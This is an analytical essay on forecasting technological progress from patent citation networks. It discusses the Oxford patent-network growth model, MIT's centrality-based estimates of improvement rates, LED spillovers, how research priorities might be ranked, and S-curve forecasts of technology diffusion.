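The unconditional result matters more for practical forecasting, because it seems to show that a forecaster in 2002 could have used the network to predict patents better. But it doesn't test whether a recent burst of activity in one technology predicts later growth in the technologies that draw on it, because the formula doesn't include the neighbours' recent growth. The formula uses constants estimated over more than fifty years, so the forecast would hardly have changed if a domain's sources had suddenly sped up in 2000.

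The formulas also suggest another source for the gain. The following argument is an inference from them, not a finding of the paper. Let m be the list of the domains' average past growth rates. The estimation sets each domain's constant to roughly its own average growth minus β times the average growth of the domains it cites, including itself. If the network stays the same over time, this is

a = (I − βW)m

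The full sum, L, exactly reverses this step, because L is the inverse of I − βW. The full forecast is then La = m, which is just each domain's own average past growth, and the network has dropped out. With the sum cut off after three steps, the forecast becomes

ĝ = (I + βW + β²W² + β³W³)(I − βW)m = m − β⁴W⁴m

The forecast is now the domain's own average growth minus a share of the average growth of domains four citation steps away. With β = 0.93, that share is about 75%. Faster past growth among these distant sources therefore lowers the forecast. Four steps probably reach a large part of the network from almost any domain, so the subtraction should put each domain's forecast below its past growth by a fairly similar amount.

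The discount is large. If all domains have the same constant, the cut-off sum multiplies it by 3.6, while the full sum would multiply it by 14.3. Domains that had all grown at 4% a year would therefore get a forecast of about 1%. If patenting then stalled for seven years, roughly as US patenting did between 2002 and 2009, a forecast of 4% a year would end up 32% too high, and the discounted forecast only 7% too high. This improvement would not require any useful information about which technologies draw on which.

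This doesn't prove that the actual gain of about 20 points arose in the same way. The network changes, and the full forecast is higher for a domain that has moved its citations towards faster-growing sources. Acemoglu and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 over ten years between successive networks of their 36 broad fields. Buarque found correlations above 0.6 in Europe for four-digit classes like the Oxford domains, so such changes could matter more at that level. Pichler and colleagues also chose the cut-off using the years before 2003, so they didn't tune the discount to the later stall.

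A randomised network would be a good test of whether the links improve the forecasts. It would keep the same β and three-step cut-off, and so apply a similar discount, but its links would be meaningless. An even simpler benchmark would pool the domains, either by predicting one common growth rate for all of them or by shrinking every domain's past growth by a common factor chosen on the 1988–2002 data. If the real network beat both, the difference would be attributable to its links. The paper's supplement compares the network model with alternative benchmarks, but the main text does not identify them or give their results.

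## What patent growth says about technical progress and research policy

Even an accurate forecast of patent numbers may be a poor guide to technical progress. In solar power, for example, patents record what inventors have claimed, watts per dollar measure performance and cost, and the electricity that panels generate worldwide measures adoption. These can change at very different rates. Pichler and colleagues measure only patents, and suggest future research on how patenting and network position are linked to falling costs.

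### Patents and falling costs

Technologies with more patents don't generally improve faster. Christopher Benson, who studied improvement rates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told MIT News in 2015 that 3D printing had 300 to 500 patents but was improving as fast as semiconductors, which had about 150,000.

The Oxford study concerns growth in patenting, though, and patenting can grow fast even in a field with few patents. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports that an earlier study by Christopher Magee and colleagues found performance kept improving exponentially even where patent numbers did not grow exponentially. This makes sense if each year's inventions improve a technology by a similar percentage. A field that produces 500 patents every year has no growth in patenting, but its products may be getting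 10% better each year.

Costs can also fall for reasons that don't appear in patent records. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, start from an equation for the cost of a solar installation and look for the innovations that changed each term. For the panels, the equation essentially divides the cost of materials and manufacturing by the power they deliver. If a new cell design raises efficiency from 15% to 20% and a panel costs the same to make, the cost per watt falls by a quarter. A larger factory can also lower the cost per watt without any new invention.

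Kavlak and colleagues studied innovations instead of patents partly because some improvements may never have led to a patent. This matters most for installation, where, for example, faster permitting cuts labour costs. They also found that solar power benefited from advances in other industries, especially semiconductors and electronics. That finding supports the general idea behind the Oxford model, but a patent network would capture only part of the process.

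### Estimating improvement rates from citations

Magee's group at MIT has used patent citations to estimate how fast technologies improve. In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) tested several patent measures on 30 technologies with known improvement rates. The best predictor was the centrality of the patents cited by a technology's patents.

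A patent is central if it lies on many of the citation paths that connect other patents. Older patents and those in heavily cited fields would score higher for that reason alone, so Triulzi and colleagues compare each patent's centrality with its centrality in randomised networks. They then average the results for each technology and estimate its yearly improvement rate as

K = c × e^(6.16X − 5.02)

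Here X is the average centrality of the cited patents, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c (about 1.2) corrects for fitting the equation in logarithms. Raising X by 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.85. Centrality accounts for 64% of the variance in the logarithm of the measured rates.

To choose the predictor, they repeatedly fitted the regression to a random half of the technologies and tested it on the other half. They then fitted the final equation to all 30. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published the measured and estimated rates, including these:

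| Technology | Performance measure | Measured rate per year | Estimated rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical data transmission | Bandwidth and distance per dollar | 65.1% | 37.5% |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| LEDs | Light per lamp | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Electronic computation | Computations per second | 33.0% | 102.0% |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 29.3% | 12.4% |
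| Solar photovoltaics | Watts per dollar | 9.5% | 16.1% |
| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 9.2% | 6.6% |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1.2% | 4.8% |

Of the 30 estimates, 21 are within a factor of two of the measured rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fast-improving technology such as memory chips from a slow one such as corn, but too rough for many choices between similar technologies. Solar and wind, for example, improved at almost the same measured rate, but solar's estimated rate is more than twice wind's. The rates also depend on which measure of performance is used. The figure for batteries does not reflect how much cheaper they became.

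Singh and colleagues extended the method to almost the whole US patent system. They paired every class in the older US classification with every class in the international one, and treated the patents shared by each pair as a possible technology. Two classes for internal combustion engines, for example, share 20,575 patents. They discarded overlaps that were smaller than chance would produce or had fewer than 100 patents. The remaining 1,757 technologies contain 97% of the patents in their data for 1976 to 2015. For the estimates, they used the centrality of each technology's own patents three years after grant.

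The estimated rates of improvement run from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatment, such as hair removal, to 228.8% for managing computer networks. More than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 exceed 36.5%, the rate for computer chips, and the 20 fastest all involve software.

The highest estimated rates are hard to take literally. The rates are exponents of an exponential curve, so 228.8% means performance improves almost tenfold every year, or more than eight billion-fold in a decade. None of the 30 technologies used to fit the equation improved by more than about 65% a year. Electronic computation had the most central cited patents of the 30, and the original equation overestimated its rate threefold. The ranking of software technologies is therefore probably more reliable than their estimated rates.

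Singh and colleagues also report that the number of patents in a technology explains only about 2% of the variation in its estimated rate of improvement. But the relationship is weak partly because the centrality measure already adjusts for the size of a patent's class. Benson's comparison is better evidence because it uses measured improvement.

The MIT equation predicts a different quantity from the Oxford forecasts, and it gives each technology one long-run rate, so it can't identify the year in which progress speeds up. It bases that rate on the technology's position in the citation network, whereas the Oxford model uses the growth of neighbouring domains. Singh and colleagues suggest that technologies citing central patents may improve faster because they receive more ideas from elsewhere. But they also mention that other technologies may make more use of fast-improving ones, in which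 case centrality would partly be a result of improvement.

### How LEDs borrowed from other fields

A detailed history of one technology can show which advances came from elsewhere. In *Rapid technological progress in white light-emitting diodes* (2025), Michael Weinold, Sergey Kolesnikov, Laura Díaz Anadón and colleagues examined the development of LED lighting. Weinold attributes the improvement in the quality of LED light largely to spillovers, which are advances originally made for a different industry or product, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *Targeted funding of innovation for the energy transition*.

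One example is indium tin oxide, which conducts electricity and lets light through. Aircraft makers had long used it to heat cockpit windows to keep ice off, and LED developers needed a material with the same two properties. Another is the phosphor coating that turns an LED's blue light into white. Early phosphors gave only a cold white light, until a chance conversation between two professors at a conference led to a phosphor that made warm white light possible.

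A citation network might show the link to the aircraft material if LED patents cited the earlier patents on it, but it would not record the conversation. Neither the MIT measure nor the Oxford measure would show warmer light as progress, since the MIT measure tracks light per lamp and the Oxford measure counts patents.

The research project behind the LED study also measured costs directly. *Light-Emitting Diode (LED) Manufacturing Cost Model* (2024) contains separate cost models for about 2003, 2012 and 2020. Researchers can use this approach to trace savings to specific improvements, but they need detailed data on each technology. The Oxford model covers about 650 domains at once, but it can't show which ideas moved between them or what effect those ideas had.

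### Using the network to choose research

Pichler and colleagues conclude that a government wanting to speed up a technology should also consider the fields around it. Their motive is the transition to low-carbon energy, and they mention solar and wind power in particular. The matrix L from their growth model can be used to rank fields, since the largest entries in row i mark those whose research would help domain i most.

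Most domains' growth is affected more by their own research than by research in any other domain. Using the estimates for 1-year growth, Pichler and colleagues found five exceptions, including multipurpose hand tools (B25F) and emergency protective circuits (H02H). All five rely heavily on diagnosis, surgery and identification (A61B), which also has the largest total effect on other domains.

A simple example shows how the model can produce the odd result that hand tools depend more on surgery (A61B) than on hand tools. Suppose a domain makes 5% of its citations to itself and 30% to A61B, while A61B makes 90% of its citations to itself. With β = 0.85, and ignoring all other links, the domain's own entry in L is about 1.04 and its entry for A61B is about 1.13. The direct link to A61B contributes only 0.85 × 0.3, or about 0.26, of the second entry. The rest arises because research in A61B builds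 on earlier A61B research, which multiplies the effect of any extra research there.

The citation shares behind such a result may also not be typical of hand tools in general. A patent for a powered surgical stapler could plausibly be classified under surgery, hand tools and protective circuits. The network counts citations, so a patent that cites 500 others has a hundred times the weight of one that cites 5. A few surgical patents with very long reference lists could therefore dominate the citations of a small domain. Funders should check this possible explanation before supporting surgical research as a way to improve drills.

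More generally, the ranking ignores cost. L compares equal increases in the *growth rate* of research, which can cost very different amounts in different fields. Suppose the world spends $10 billion a year on research in A61B and $100 million on research in the domain from the example. Making research grow one percentage point faster would cost an extra $100 million in the first year in A61B and $1 million in the domain. The entries in L are nearly equal, so a dollar spent on the domain's own research would be about 90 times as effective as a dollar spent on A61B. Pichler and colleagues have no data on research spending, so they can't make this comparison.

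L also describes a permanent change. In the model, a one-off 10% rise in research effort eventually leaves a domain with more knowledge than it would have had otherwise, but the domain's growth returns to its old rate. Growth stays higher only if research effort grows faster indefinitely, which is a much bigger commitment than most research programmes make.

A government might instead want to raise growth in technology as a whole. For this, Pichler and colleagues add up a domain's effects on all domains, weighting each by its share of total knowledge. In their two-technology example, research in either technology has an effect of 1.5 on that technology and 0.5 on the other. If the first holds 20% of all knowledge and the second 80%, faster research growth in the first scores 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and in the second 1.3. The second scores higher only because it is larger. The full formula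 also has a term for changes in these shares, but it doesn't include costs either.

*Why Britain?*, a study of the Industrial Revolution, addresses the more practical question of how to divide researchers among fields. It is easier to see what is given up by moving a researcher from one field to another than by making a field's research grow one point faster. In the study's model, overall growth is highest when more researchers work in the more central technology sectors. The study uses British patents from 1700 to 1849 and French patents from 1791 to 1844 to examine whether this mattered historically.

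Even with good cost data, the ranking would be reliable only if the links in L were causal, and shared booms or shared patents could produce many of the same links. The network would also have to stay fixed while the policy takes effect. Pichler and colleagues assume a fixed network for mathematical convenience and suggest that others study how the links change. Such changes could alter the ranking. LED developers, for example, presumably had little reason to cite work on cockpit windows before they took an interest in indium tin oxide, so a ranking from those years would probably have given that work little weight.

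Weinold advises funding fundamental research, especially where scientists don't yet fully understand the physics or chemistry involved. He argues that people can search for a useful idea in another field only if they know what they need. The Oxford network contains patents but no scientific papers, so researchers can't use it to compare basic science with research in a neighbouring technology. *The rise of science in low-carbon energy technologies* (2021), by Kerstin Hötte, Pichler and Lafond, covers the role of science.

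Studies differ on how important outside knowledge has been for solar power. Kavlak and colleagues cite some research that found knowledge from other technologies less important for solar than for wind, and some that found large outside contributions to growing silicon crystals and coating cells. The 4-digit classes don't help much here, because the version of the CPC that the Oxford study used put solar cells in the same class as computer chips, H01L. A ranking for that class would mostly concern semiconductors in general.

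### Fields that don't exist yet

Policy for new technology also has to deal with fields that nobody has named yet. The Oxford model has a fixed list of domains, so it can predict growth in an existing domain but not the appearance of a new one. The US patent office, for example, had no class for nanotechnology until 2004. New fields often start as unusual combinations of old ones, which would at first appear in a citation network as a few weak links that are hard to tell from chance.

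The MIT method has a similar limitation. Singh and colleagues excluded 11,385 overlaps between classes because each overlap contained fewer than 100 patents. They hold only 2.3% of all patents, so excluding them barely affects a survey of existing technology. But a new field may well begin in one of them, and 3D printing shows that a field with a few hundred patents can improve as fast as semiconductors.

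Extending past trends is also risky for fields that already exist. Archibugi, Mariella and Vezzani (2025), in *What next?*, projected patent trends to 2030 and found that the fastest-growing technologies of the coming years may differ considerably from those of the past. If so, the Oxford model, which is fitted to fifty years of growth, could miss the most important changes.

### Oxford's later forecasting work

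Pichler and colleagues also proposed combining the patent network with data on trade between industries. Hötte did something similar for US manufacturing in a 2023 *Research Policy* paper. The group's forecasting has relied more on other methods. Lafond's 2025 review of a decade of work at INET Oxford cites the patent study and lists patent networks as a keyword, but it mainly covers time series models of performance curves, which track how a technology's cost or performance changes.

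Two rules describe many of these curves. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If each doubling cuts cost by 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years, both rules predict a 20% fall every two years. If that doubling time changes, only Wright's law predicts that costs will fall at a different rate. Singh and colleagues cite work by Lafond and others on military products in the Second World War, where growing experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

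Farmer now leads the Oxford Martin Programme on Forecasting Technological Change. According to INET Oxford, the programme studies which technologies are likely to advance, which might develop fast enough to endanger humanity, and how quickly new technologies will spread. It focuses on the energy transition and on the spread and performance of artificial intelligence, and plans to publish its data through Our World in Data, a website of statistics on global problems.

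In its August 2026 working paper, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues forecast adoption using data they collected on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Adoption typically follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and finally levelling off. The best-known version, the logistic curve, is symmetric. But in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis that contains an earlier version of the paper, Wagenvoort (2026) found that real adoption is systematically asymmetric. The paper therefore uses the more flexible Bertalanffy–Richards curve.

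Wagenvoort and colleagues tested the method by making forecasts from past data and comparing them with what followed. Even when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level, central forecasts made decades ahead were typically within a factor of two of the true figure. This test is much broader than the patent study's, which started from a single year, 2002. But it benefits from some hindsight, because the data include only technologies that completed an S-curve, and in 2026 nobody can be sure which young technologies will do so.

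They forecast with 90% probability that in 2050 solar power will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, and wind between 4,000 and 17,000. The median for solar is about 85,000, similar to the world's total consumption of useful energy today. The thesis had given a similar median for solar but a wider range, from 13,000 to 470,000. These forecasts don't require patent data, and they can also be used to forecast costs, since Wright's law predicts costs from cumulative production.
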